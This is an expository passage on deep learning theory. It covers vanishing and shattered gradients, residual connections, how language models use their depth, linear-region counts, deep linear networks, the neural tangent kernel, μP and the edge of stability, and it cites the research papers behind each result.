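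In random networks of constant width, χ governs this product too. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that the average squared error is multiplied by χ at each step back, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. To derive this, they had to assume, incorrectly, that the backward pass uses different random weights from the forward pass. Even so, in networks of 240 layers with 300 units each, the measured gradients grew or shrank exponentially at close to the predicted rate. It makes intuitive sense that χ governs both directions, because if a network sends all inputs to the same output, changing an early weight makes hardly any difference either.

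A deep network can also fail to train because its layers lose information about the input, even when its gradients stay stable in size. Schoenholz and colleagues separated these two effects with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Near the boundary, dropout leaves the size of the gradients stable, but it makes two copies of the same input drift apart, because different units are off for each. With only about 1% of units off, networks deeper than about 100 layers could not learn. The depth at which training failed followed the loss of correlation between the copies, not the size of the gradients. This also explains why an optimizer that rescales small gradients, as Adam does, doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can make an update larger but cannot restore information that the layers have removed.

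A ReLU's slope is 1 for half of typical inputs and 0 for the other half, so its average squared slope is 1/2 and χ = σ_w²/2. Giving each weight a variance of 2/n puts the network at the boundary, where χ is exactly 1, and is now a standard initialisation.

It fixes the gradient only on average. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, studied the rate at which one output of a random ReLU network changes with one input. With this initialisation the average of the squared rate is 1/n_0, where n_0 is the number of inputs, at any depth. But the average of its fourth power, which shows how unevenly the squared rates are spread, is at least

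(2/n_0²) · e^(β/2), where β = 1/n_1 + 1/n_2 + … + 1/n_(d−1)

The n_1, n_2 and so on are the widths of the hidden layers, meaning those between input and output. Hanin also proved an upper limit that is exponential in β. For a network with 100 hidden layers, the exponential factor in the lower limit comes to:

| Width of each layer | β | e^(β/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.65 |
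| 10 | 10 | 148 |

In the narrow network, most rates are far below average and a few are far above it, so no single learning rate suits all the weights. One narrow layer can cause much of this unevenness. Two layers of 100 units have β = 0.02, but moving 80 units from one to the other nearly triples β, to 0.056. For a given number of units, equal widths give the smallest β. In an experiment on handwritten digits, averaged over 100 runs per architecture, networks with a larger β took longer to reach 20% accuracy, twice the accuracy of random guessing.

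When all layers have the same width, β is roughly depth divided by width. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) reports that this ratio acts as a random network's effective depth. Extra width can therefore offset some of the effect of extra layers.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient of reasonable size can also be of little use. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, built random ReLU networks with a single input and 200 units per layer, and plotted the slope of the output at 256 points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from point to point. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and knowing the slope at one point did not help predict the slope at the next.

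The explanation comes from counting paths. A path from a unit to the output contributes to that unit's gradient only if every unit along it is on. Suppose half the units in each layer are on for any one input, and a quarter are on for both of two given inputs. Then at each layer, only half of the units that are on for the first input are also on for the second. The paths that the two inputs share thin out by half per layer, and the correlation between their gradients is

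1/2^L

where L is the number of layers between the unit and the output. For 24 layers this is about 0.00000006.

Unrelated gradients hurt training because each update averages the gradients of a batch, and unrelated ones mostly cancel. Momentum has a similar weakness, since it relies on gradients being similar from one step to the next. Balduzzi and colleagues saw the same loss of structure in image networks of up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, where the average gradient of a batch shrank relative to its spread as depth increased.

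Balduzzi and colleagues also tested whether shattering causes training to fail, by removing it and changing little else. Their "looks linear" initialisation pairs the units so that the network starts as a linear function, using the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so its gradients don't shatter. Ordinary networks got steadily worse with depth, and at 198 layers the standard ReLU network did worse than a linear model, which reaches 40% accuracy. Networks with the new initialisation performed about as well as residual networks, which were by then the usual remedy. This is good evidence that shattering causes much of the difficulty in training very deep plain networks. However, the calculation applies only at initialisation. They expected shattering to lessen during training, but left its later effects an open problem.

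### Why deeper networks trained worse, and the repair

By 2015, careful initialisation and batch normalization had made it possible to train networks with tens of layers, but adding more layers had begun to make them less accurate. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. The 56-layer network had higher error on both the test images and the training images, which ruled out overfitting, where a network fits its training data too closely and does badly on new data.

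This is odd, because the deeper network can represent everything the shallower one can. If 20 of its layers were copies of the trained ones and the other 36 passed their input on unchanged, the two networks would compute the same function. Gradient descent did not find this solution or anything as good. The problem appeared on ImageNet too, and tripling the number of updates did not remove it.

Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients were to blame, because their plain networks already used batch normalization and they found that the gradients had healthy sizes. They suspected that very deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, but did not know why. The shattering that Balduzzi and colleagues described two years later is a plausible explanation. Without batch normalization, many units deep in a plain network are on for every input or off for every input, which wastes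 them but keeps the gradients of different inputs related. Normalization puts these units to use by making most of them turn on for about half of the inputs, but gradients shatter fastest under that condition.

The repair that He and colleagues proposed is the residual connection. A block of layers no longer computes its output from scratch. It computes a change, F, and adds it to its input:

h_l = h_(l−1) + F_l(h_(l−1))

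A block can now pass the signal on unchanged by making F zero, which is much easier than reproducing its input through several nonlinear layers. In the backward pass through a network with one unit per layer, each block multiplies the error by 1 + s_l, where s_l is the slope of F_l. Expanding the product (1 + s_1)(1 + s_2)… gives 1 plus many other terms, and the 1 corresponds to a copy of the error that reaches the earliest layer unchanged.

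The error rates of He and colleagues, in per cent, show the difference. On ImageNet, extra depth made the plain network slightly worse and the residual network better:

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

On CIFAR-10, the test error of residual networks fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110, while the error of a plain network with 110 layers stayed above 60%. A residual network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty to a training error below 0.1%. Its test error was 7.93%, worse than with 110 layers, and this time He and colleagues attributed the difference to overfitting.

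Residual connections alone do not limit the size of the gradient. If every s_l is 0.1, a hundred blocks again multiply the error by about 13,800. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated that in a random residual network without normalization, the average squared gradient doubles with every block, so a hundred blocks multiply it by 2^100, or about 10^30. The correlation between gradients also still falls exponentially, as (3/4)^L instead of 1/2^L.

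With normalization, the squared gradient grows in proportion to depth instead of exponentially. Each block adds about one unit of variance to the running sum, so after l blocks the variance is about l. Normalization divides the sum by its size before the next block uses it, so later blocks respond less to changes in the sum. The squared gradient then grows by a factor of about 1 + 1/l per block instead of 2, and the factors 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on multiply to L. A hundred layers enlarge the squared gradient a hundredfold, not by 10^30. The correlation between gradients now falls roughly as 1/√L. If the network also multiplies each block's output by 0.1, the squared gradient only doubles over 100 layers, and the predicted correlation between the gradients of two typical inputs is 0.7, compared with a value indistinguishable from zero in a plain network of the same depth.

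Initialization sets the average stretch per layer to 1 before the first update. Normalization keeps signals at a reasonable size as the weights change. Residual connections keep the gradients of different inputs related, provided that something limits the growth of the sum. They reduce the harm that extra depth does to training but don't always eliminate it. In the simplified networks of *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.54 times as high without residual connections and 1.51 times as high with them.

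### How language models use their depth

Transformer language models use residual connections throughout, so each layer adds its output to a running sum, which is a list of numbers for each token. In most recent models, a layer first normalizes a copy of this sum and works from the copy, leaving the sum itself unnormalized. This is called pre-layer normalization. It makes training stable, but the sum keeps growing, so a late layer adds a change of ordinary size to a very large total.

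Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is why nearly half the layers in widely used models contribute less than expected. They found the pattern in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. As the variance of the sum grows, the Jacobian of a late layer approaches that of a layer that does nothing, so the layer contributes little to training. To counter this, they multiply the normalized values in layer l by 1/√l, which is 1/2 in layer 4 and 1/8 in layer 64. This slows the growth of the sum and improved pre-training in models with 130 million to 7 billion weights.

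Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) reached a compatible result using different methods in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. In Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models, layers in the second half changed the running sum much less than those in the first half, and skipping one of them had much less effect on later computation and on the output. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, they found no evidence that models used more of their layers to combine intermediate results when there were more steps. When they fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallower model to those of a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seemed to spread similar computations over more layers instead of adding new kinds.

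If that is right, the number of layers overstates how many times a language model compounds a change. Its layers may still depend on each other, since Kim and Lim's measurements, described above, show that the joint effects of neighbouring layers grow during training. A layer's small change to the sum can also still matter for the answer. The findings describe particular models with a particular kind of normalization, and the success of the 1/√l scaling suggests that design is partly responsible for weak late layers.

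Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance introduced in 2024, replace the residual connection's single running sum with several parallel ones and let each layer mix them through a learned table of weights. The path that used to carry a signal unchanged from the first layer to the last now multiplies it by many learned tables, so the signal can explode. In *mHC* (2025), Xie, Wei and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek measured this in a model with 27 billion weights and found that the product of the tables could amplify a signal about 3,000 times. They fixed this by requiring that each table contain no negative numbers and that every row and every column add up to 1. Each new sum is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot amplify the signal. Multiplying two such tables gives another table of the same kind, so the guarantee holds at any depth. The computer meets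 the condition only approximately, but the measured amplification still fell to about 1.6 times.

### Possible and actual sensitivity

Stacked tents show how sensitive a deep network can be, but not how sensitive ordinary networks are. One way to study ordinary networks is to count the straight pieces in the functions they compute. Any ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, because the function can bend only where some unit switches on or off. With a single input, the number of pieces can in principle be anything from 1 to 2^N, where N is the number of units.

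Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that random networks have far fewer pieces than the maximum. Along a line through the input space, the average number of pieces at initialisation is proportional to the number of units, however they are arranged in layers. A new unit adds a bend only where the value it receives crosses its threshold. To cross many times, that value must swing up and down over a wide range, or the threshold must lie within the narrow range of smaller swings. Random weights rarely produce either. Tent networks are designed to produce many crossings, but adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to their weights and constants destroys most of their pieces.

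Training does not change the number of pieces much. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on handwritten digits to between 95% and 98% accuracy and counted the pieces along lines from the origin through training images. The count began close to the number of units, fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and it never moved far from where it started. In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they counted regions on planes through the input space. The number was about N²/2 for a network of N units, or 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. It stayed near its initial value even when the networks had to memorize corrupted labels, a task that more regions should help with.

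Rounding also makes it harder for a network to have exponentially many pieces. Karner, Kazeev and Petersen (2022), in *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation*, treated rounding errors as small random disturbances to each update. Under some assumptions about the gradients, they proved that the number of pieces along a line is unlikely to grow faster than linearly with the number of layers. In their experiments, small networks that learned simple curves stayed far below this limit, and the amount of rounding made no clear difference, so rounding can't be the main reason there were so few pieces. They also started some networks of 12 and 14 layers from hand-built weights that approximate x² with thousands of pieces, and trained them on an almost identical target. The number of pieces generally fell during training, although the error hardly changed.

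*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites similar findings from work in which regions became less dense as networks learned by reinforcement learning, and from other work in which the regions around training data were relatively simple. So a deep network can have the exponential sensitivity of stacked tents, but neither random initialisation nor ordinary training has been found to produce it. The possibility of exponentially many pieces therefore does not prove that deep networks must be unpredictable.

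The evidence that these counts are low covers only lines and planes. Hanin and Rolnick's limit on the number of regions grows very quickly with the number of inputs, and when a network has N units and more than N inputs, the limit is 2^N, which does not rule out any possible count. They also suspect that depth affects how much the count varies between random networks, but not its average.

The second gap is more serious, because the number of pieces doesn't measure how steep they are. Twenty layers that each double their input make a function with one piece and a slope of about a million. Karner and colleagues give an example with eight layers and up to 65 units per layer, in which every nonzero weight has a size between 1 and 10. In exact arithmetic, the network returns any positive input x unchanged. On a computer that keeps 16 digits, it returns 0. One path carries x, while the others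 build up a number about 10^16 times as large, which the last layers add to x and then subtract. Rounding removes x, just as it removed 0.1 from (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20. Training is unlikely to produce this network, but it shows that a function can be a single straight line and still be impossible to compute reliably. Counting pieces also cannot rule out steep directions in a trained classifier. Adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to change the classifier's label, show that such directions exist.

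## When training can be calculated in advance, and how depth interferes

Skipping ahead in a training run is usually impossible, because each gradient depends on all the updates before it. But researchers have found formulas that give the state of training at any moment for two simplified kinds of network. One is the deep linear network, which has no nonlinear functions. The other is the extremely wide network, which has so many units that no single weight needs to move far.

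### Deep linear networks

The three-layer chain from earlier is a deep linear network with one unit per layer. In its first backward pass, each weight times its own gradient gives the same number: 0.5 × (−4.5), 2 × (−1.125) and 1.5 × (−1.5) all equal −2.25. The three products stay equal throughout training, because each is the output times the rate at which the loss changes with the output. With extremely small steps, the squares of the weights therefore grow at the same rate and the differences between them never change. The square of w_2 is always 3.75 more than the square of w_1, and the square of w_3 is always 2 more. Training ends when the product of the weights is 3, so

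w_1² · (w_1² + 3.75) · (w_1² + 2) = 9

The solution is w_1 = 0.857, which gives w_2 = 2.118 and w_3 = 1.654. These are the final weights given earlier, and finding them this way takes no updates.

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) used conserved quantities of this kind to solve the training dynamics of deep linear networks with many units per layer. Depth changes how such a network learns but doesn't expand what it can compute.

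Saxe and colleagues split the task into components. Each component pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the correct outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together in the training data. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights pass each component from layer to layer without mixing it with the others. Each component then develops on its own. If u is the strength with which the network currently reproduces a component, and all layers start with equal weights for it, then

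du/dt = η · D · u^(2 − 2/D) · (s − u)

Here t is the number of updates and D is the number of layers of weights. The last factor is the remaining error. The factor before it arises because backpropagation multiplies each layer's gradient by the weights of all the other layers, which are small while u is small. With one layer the exponent is 0, so learning is fastest at the start. With two layers the exponent is 1, and in a very deep network it is close to 2.

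For two layers the solution is an S-shaped curve that starts from u_0:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u_0 − 1) · e^(−2sηt))

A component twice as strong takes about half as long to learn, so the network learns the strongest components first. The next table applies the general equation to a component with s = 1 and u_0 = 0.001. It assumes a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of layers, because Saxe and colleagues calculated that the best learning rate for deep networks falls this way.

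| Layers of weights | Time to learn the first 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 57.5 | 7.2 |
| Infinitely many | 995 | 13.3 |

With one layer, progress begins at once. In the deepest network, almost nothing happens for about 99% of the time, and then the component appears quickly. The equation gives the time of this rise in advance, although someone watching only the flat part of the curve might conclude that training had failed.

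The long wait occurs only when the network is deep and the component starts weak. If the component starts at half its final strength, two layers take 2.2 units of time to reach 90% and infinitely many take 3.1, so the extra depth adds only 0.9 units.

Saxe and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using linear networks of 3 to 100 layers, counting the input as a layer. They tried twenty learning rates at each depth and kept the one that trained the network fastest. Starting from matched weights with u_0 = 0.001, the number of updates needed rose with depth and then levelled off, and the best learning rate fell in inverse proportion to depth, as predicted.

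Training time kept growing with depth when the layers started with ordinary random weights, scaled to keep the average size of the gradients steady. It did not grow when each layer started as a random orthogonal table, which rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing its length. A product of orthogonal tables is also orthogonal, so it does not stretch or shrink any direction, however many layers there are. A product of ordinary random tables stretches a few directions greatly and shrinks most of the others, so it preserves length only on average.

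The equations assume linear layers, but in one experiment, a network with one hidden layer and a nonlinear activation function learned its components along curves similar to the predicted ones. Saxe and colleagues thought this match probably depended on the task, and they expected their solutions to become inaccurate once a network's units leave the range in which they behave almost linearly. The conserved quantities apply more widely. Simon and colleagues report that ReLU networks have them too, because rescaling a unit's weights can leave the function unchanged, as in the small network for |x|. SGD breaks these conservation laws slightly but predictably.

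### The neural tangent kernel

The second solved case uses a measure of how far a training step on one example changes the output on another. For inputs x and x′, the neural tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p) · (∂f(x′)/∂θ_p)

The sum runs over all the parameters. If a small step corrects an error on x′, the output on x changes by about

−η · K(x, x′) · (f(x′) − y′)

where y′ is the correct output for x′. In the three-layer chain, the rates found earlier give K(1, 1) = 3² + 0.75² + 1² = 10.56, and the formula predicts the same first change in the output as before, 1.58. By the end of training the kernel has risen to about 17.6, so a forecast that uses its starting value goes wrong.

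Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this problem disappears in extremely wide networks. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide at a fixed depth, the kernel at initialisation approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the starting weights, not on the seed. The kernel then stays constant throughout training.

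A network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function shows why. Suppose it has n hidden units and computes

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σ_i a_i · w_i · x

Each weight's gradient contains the factor 1/√n, so each weight moves by about 1/√n. Each movement separately changes the output by about 1/n, and all n units together change it by about 1. An interaction term contains the movements of both a_i and w_i, so it is smaller by another factor of 1/√n. Even if all the interaction terms have the same sign, their sum is about 1/√n, or one hundredth for 10,000 units. The interactions that made the chain's output overshoot therefore become negligible, although the output still changes a lot.

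The output then depends on the weights in a straight line, and training becomes a form of linear regression. For a squared loss and very small steps, the final output on any input x is

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f_0)

Here f_0(x) is the output before training, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training example, K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples, and y − f_0 lists the untrained network's errors on the training examples. With only one training example, x_1, training changes the output on x by K(x, x_1)/K(x_1, x_1) times the change on x_1. If this ratio is one half, the output on x moves half as far as the output on x_1.

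The formula gives the trained network's output on one new input, the hardest of the four targets, without training the network. The seed affects this output only by changing the untrained network's outputs. Across seeds, the final output on input x follows a bell curve. Jacot and colleagues can calculate its mean and spread, and the spread is zero on the training examples.

The errors split into components that each shrink as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ depends on the kernel and the data. Each component starts shrinking as soon as training begins, but the rates can differ widely. For 512 handwritten digits, the three largest values of λ were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the second component takes about 42 times as long as the first to shrink by the same factor.

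Jacot and colleagues compared the theory with networks of finite width. In networks of depth 4, the kernel grew noticeably over 200 training steps at a width of 500, but hardly changed at 10,000. When they trained networks on just four points, the spread of outputs over ten random starts was close to the predicted bell curve even at a width of 50. The tasks were very small, but the results show that the formula can work at modest widths when the network is shallow.

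### Depth against width

The proof keeps the depth fixed while the width grows, so the ratio of depth to width goes to zero. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed what happens when it does not. For random ReLU networks with the standard initialisation, depth d and width n, the average squared kernel value divided by the square of the average grows as

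E[K(x, x)²] / E[K(x, x)]² ≃ e^(5d/n)

If every seed gave the same kernel, this ratio would be 1. The sign ≃ means the two sides agree up to constant factors that the theorem doesn't specify, so the formula describes how the ratio grows but can't give its value for a particular network.

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, derived the exact value for networks in which both depth and width are large. When there are far fewer inputs than units per layer, and r is depth divided by width, the ratio is

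e^(5r)/(2r) · [1 − (1 − e^(−4r))/(4r)]

The table applies this to two networks that each have about ten million weights:

| Shape | Depth/width | Ratio | Standard deviation of the kernel, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers of 1,000 units | 0.01 | 1.04 | 19% |
| 100 layers of 316 units | 0.316 | 3.33 | 153% |

The average kernel predicts the kernel from any one seed reasonably well in the shallow network, but it is nearly useless in the deep one because the typical deviation is larger than the average. Seleznova and Kutyniok checked their exact formulas by sampling 500 random initialisations per network, at widths of 100, 200 and 500, and the measured ratios closely matched the predictions.

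The kernel also moves more during training in deep networks. For a first step on a single example with a squared loss, Hanin and Nica showed that the kernel's average relative change grows as

d²/(n · n_0) · e^(5d/n)

where n_0 is the number of inputs. At a fixed depth this falls towards zero as the width grows, in agreement with Jacot and colleagues. Between the two shapes in the table, the factor d²/n alone increases more than 300 times.

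Starting with smaller weights, in the ordered phase, can keep the kernel steady. Seleznova and Kutyniok proved that the kernel's spread then disappears in the limit even when depth and width grow together, and that the kernel of a very deep network can stay approximately constant during training only in this phase. But gradients also vanish in this phase, so the network can hardly learn anything even though its kernel is easy to predict.

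### What a fixed kernel costs

Even when training works, a fixed kernel has the serious drawback that the hidden units' values on each example hardly change from their random starting values. Researchers call this lazy training. The network combines features it had at the start, where a feature is a property of the input that hidden units respond to. In feature learning, also called rich training, the hidden units change to pick out properties that matter for the task.

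Simon and colleagues report that formulas based on a fixed kernel often overestimate how many examples a real network needs. Several lines of work have proved that networks which learn features need fewer examples than any fixed-kernel method on certain tasks, because they find the few directions in the data that determine the answer. However, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) note in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* that lazy training is often competitive in fully connected networks, and that nobody has a principled explanation for this.

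The deviations that make the kernel forecast inaccurate therefore also allow an ordinary network to learn features. Hanin and Nica suggested that a network with large depth and width, but a small ratio of depth to width, would be stable enough to train and flexible enough to adapt its features to the data. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a 2021 textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, bases its theory on the same ratio. When the ratio is zero, the infinite-width formulas hold and the network learns no features. When it is small, the network learns features and the corrections to those formulas are small enough to calculate. When it is large, networks with different seeds differ so much that no such calculation describes a typical one.

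Scaling down a network's output, like adding depth, can take it out of the lazy regime. In a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues, later repeated by Simon and colleagues, a two-layer network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three hidden units. When the output was multiplied by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss fell. When it was multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions used by the three-unit network. The larger the factor, the less the weights need to move to fit the target.

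Even an infinitely wide network can learn features. In the two-layer example above, if 1/n replaces 1/√n, each weight has to move by about 1, however many units there are. The interaction terms then stay as large as the separate effects, and the kernel changes. The kernel formula is therefore simple because of how the network is scaled as well as how wide it is.

### Orthogonal weights and random variation

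Combette and colleagues showed in August 2026 that much of the random variation in deep networks comes from drawing the weights independently, as is usual. They studied fully connected networks with smooth, bounded activation functions such as the sine. With independent weights, each layer stretches some directions slightly more than others. These differences accumulate across layers, so the relative variance in the size of the signal grows in proportion to depth divided by width. Orthogonal weights avoid this uneven stretching, and the relative variance then depends on width but not on depth.

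Orthogonal weights also improve the kernel. In a network with several outputs, the kernel for a pair of inputs is a table, and the spread of its eigenvalues measures how unevenly training would correct different combinations of outputs. Combette and colleagues found that making a network four times as deep doubles this spread with independent weights and halves it with orthogonal ones. Experiments with sine networks of up to 1,024 layers, each 1,024 units wide, agreed with these rates. With independent weights, further deviations appeared once the depth approached the width.

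Orthogonal weights seem to offer a better trade-off than small weights. According to Combette and colleagues, earlier work showed that orthogonal weights suppress the harmful growth but preserve the corrections that make feature learning possible. Their own results apply only to initialisation, and their assumptions exclude the ReLU. They show that the large differences between deep networks with different seeds are partly due to a design choice, but they do not show that trained networks end up alike.

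### Deep networks with a stable limit

The dependence on depth divided by width also assumes a network without residual connections. In a residual network, designers can multiply each layer's contribution by a factor c that shrinks as the number of layers L grows:

h_l = h_(l−1) + c · F_l(h_(l−1))

In the random residual networks described earlier, which lack this factor, each block doubles the average squared gradient. With c = 1/√L, each block multiplies it by only 1 + 1/L. A network of 100 blocks therefore multiplies it by 1.01^100, and a network of 1,000 blocks by 1.001^1000, both of which are about 2.7.

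Factors of 1/√L and 1/L both give stable limits, but of different kinds. At initialisation, the layers' contributions point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so L contributions of size 1/√L add up to about 1, and the running sum moves through the layers like a random walk. With a factor of 1/L, unrelated contributions add up to almost nothing. The layers have a large effect only once training has made their contributions point the same way, and the sum then changes smoothly from layer to layer. According to Simon and colleagues, experiments with transformers show that the two factors lead to qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which limit matters more. They also report that with suitable scaling it doesn't matter whether width or depth goes to infinity first, so the ratio between them no longer determines the outcome.

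These limits help developers find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, where testing many rates would take too much computation. Under the usual scaling, the best rate changes with the model's size, so it can't be reused. Greg Yang and Edward Hu therefore wrote each setting as a constant times a power of the width, and asked which powers keep training stable and useful as the width goes to infinity. They found that under each such scaling, the features either stay frozen, as with the fixed kernel, or change during training. The scaling with changing features is called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

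Yang and colleagues tested μP in 2022 on transformers of different widths, trained on Wikipedia text. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate fell as the models became wider. Under μP it stayed nearly constant, so the best rate found on a narrow model was close to the best for a wide one. Later work extended the method to depth. CompleteP, which Dey and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the 1/L factor to carry settings over to deeper transformers. Engineers can therefore calculate how to adjust for extra layers, which counters the claim that depth makes training unmanageable. The method helps them choose settings that will work well, but it does not predict the trained model's weights or answers.

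The theory behind μP also doesn't fully explain its success. It describes models of infinite width, while real models are narrow compared with the amount of data they train on. A search on a small model is useful only if the best settings also stop changing at modest widths. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that a few statistics of the network stabilize quickly as width increases and largely determine the best settings.

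Much of this work rests on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that a finite network is a rough approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid of points. If so, making a network smaller saves computation but usually makes its performance worse. The hypothesis is neither precise nor proven. Simon and colleagues say it would be false if the effects of finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

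### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. They want it to start from the rules of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. Solvable networks and infinite limits are two of their five lines of evidence.

The third is that some averages follow simple laws, such as the scaling laws for the loss and the regularity in its curvature called the edge of stability. Another example is neural collapse. Late in the training of a classifier, the last hidden layer's values for images of the same class cluster tightly, and the centres of the clusters are equally far apart.

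The fourth is that theory can separate the effects of different training settings. For example, if engineers double both the learning rate and the batch size in SGD and halve the number of updates, training follows nearly the same path. Calculations that treat SGD as a continuous process with random noise predict this.

The last is that different networks often develop similar internal representations. This can happen even when they have different seeds, architectures or kinds of data, and the similarity tends to increase with size and performance. If this holds generally, a theory could ignore many details of a particular model. But recent work has found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

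Simon and colleagues also answer several objections, including that researchers have looked for a theory for decades and would have found it by now. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that theorists can now test ideas quickly on real networks, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. These are good reasons to keep trying, but they aren't evidence that the search will succeed.

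Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are far too simple for us to learn much about language models from them. Simon and colleagues concede that a theory of whole language models will take a long time, but point out that partial theories are already useful, as μP shows. There is also some evidence that the fixed-kernel approximation describes the fine-tuning of language models fairly well, which would make it more relevant to current systems than its failure to describe training from scratch suggests.

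A harder objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues agree that it needs both. Even the solved cases support the objection, because the strengths s in a deep linear network and the kernel table K in a wide network both come from the training examples. A forecaster who can't describe those examples can therefore do little with the equations.

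Some people also expect AI to understand itself before humans do, which would make the effort pointless. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human scientists working with AI will make the main advances. They add that to oversee AI systems, people will need a theory they can follow. This second reply would hold even if the first, which is a guess about the pace of AI research, proved wrong.

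The largest gap is the lack of a general, solvable mathematical model of learning in deep networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs, as real ones are. Deep linear networks are nonlinear only in their weights, and networks with a fixed kernel are nonlinear only in their inputs. Researchers have solved some models with both kinds of nonlinearity, such as two-layer networks whose activation function squares its input, but each solution depends on special assumptions about the data or the network. Simon and colleagues put finding a general model first on their list of open problems.

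## Large learning steps and the limit of stable training

The formulas for deep linear networks and very wide networks assume extremely small steps. Practical training takes much larger ones to save computation, and large steps can make training unstable even with only one weight to adjust.

Suppose the loss is a valley of the form ½ · a · x², where x is a weight's distance from its best value and a is the valley's curvature. The gradient is a · x, so each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance by

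1 − η · a

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, this factor is −0.9. Each step takes the weight to the other side of the valley but slightly closer to the bottom, and after 50 steps only 0.5% of the original distance is left. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far from the bottom as it started. The weight approaches the bottom only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 here.

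A network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions. Its sharpness is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, or more exactly the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each weight. If the loss were a quadratic function of the weights, gradient descent with learning rate η would diverge whenever the sharpness was above 2/η, however gently the loss curved in other directions.

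With a squared loss, the sharpness of a single layer, y = w · x, is the same at every w, but the sharpness of the three-layer chain depends on its weights. It is 9 at the starting weights and rises to 17.6 if the chain trains to an output of 3 with extremely small steps. At a learning rate of 0.15, the limit is 13.3, so the sharpness starts below the limit but is above it at that solution.

### The edge of stability

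Real networks also become sharper as they train. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during gradient descent that used all the training data in every update. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it kept rising, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it crossed 2/η, the weights swung back and forth in the sharpest direction, further each time, until the loss jumped.

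The sharpness then stayed at or just above 2/η for most of the remaining training, whereas in a perfect valley training would have diverged. The loss often rose from one step to the next but fell over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate partway through a run, raising the 2/η limit from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately started to climb again until it reached the new limit.

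Training can stay below the edge, but it then takes far longer. In one standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were tiny. For training to stay stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in shallow networks, in wide ones and on easy tasks. But they also saw the edge of stability in a network with one hidden layer, so it doesn't require great depth. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers have proved that deep linear networks sharpen as they train, but nobody has a quantitative explanation of sharpening in realistic nonlinear networks.

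The rule is also less exact for SGD, where the sharpness doesn't always settle and no formula predicts its value. Larger steps and smaller batches do both lead to lower sharpness.

### How oscillation limits the sharpness

The three-layer chain shows how training can survive above the limit. With a learning rate of 0.15, its output goes from 1.5 to 4.40, 0.81, 2.88, 3.13, 2.84, 3.17 and 2.80, so the swings around the target of 3 are soon growing. But the differences between the squares of the weights, which stay fixed when the steps are tiny, now change too. Each update multiplies the difference between the squares of w_1 and w_2 by

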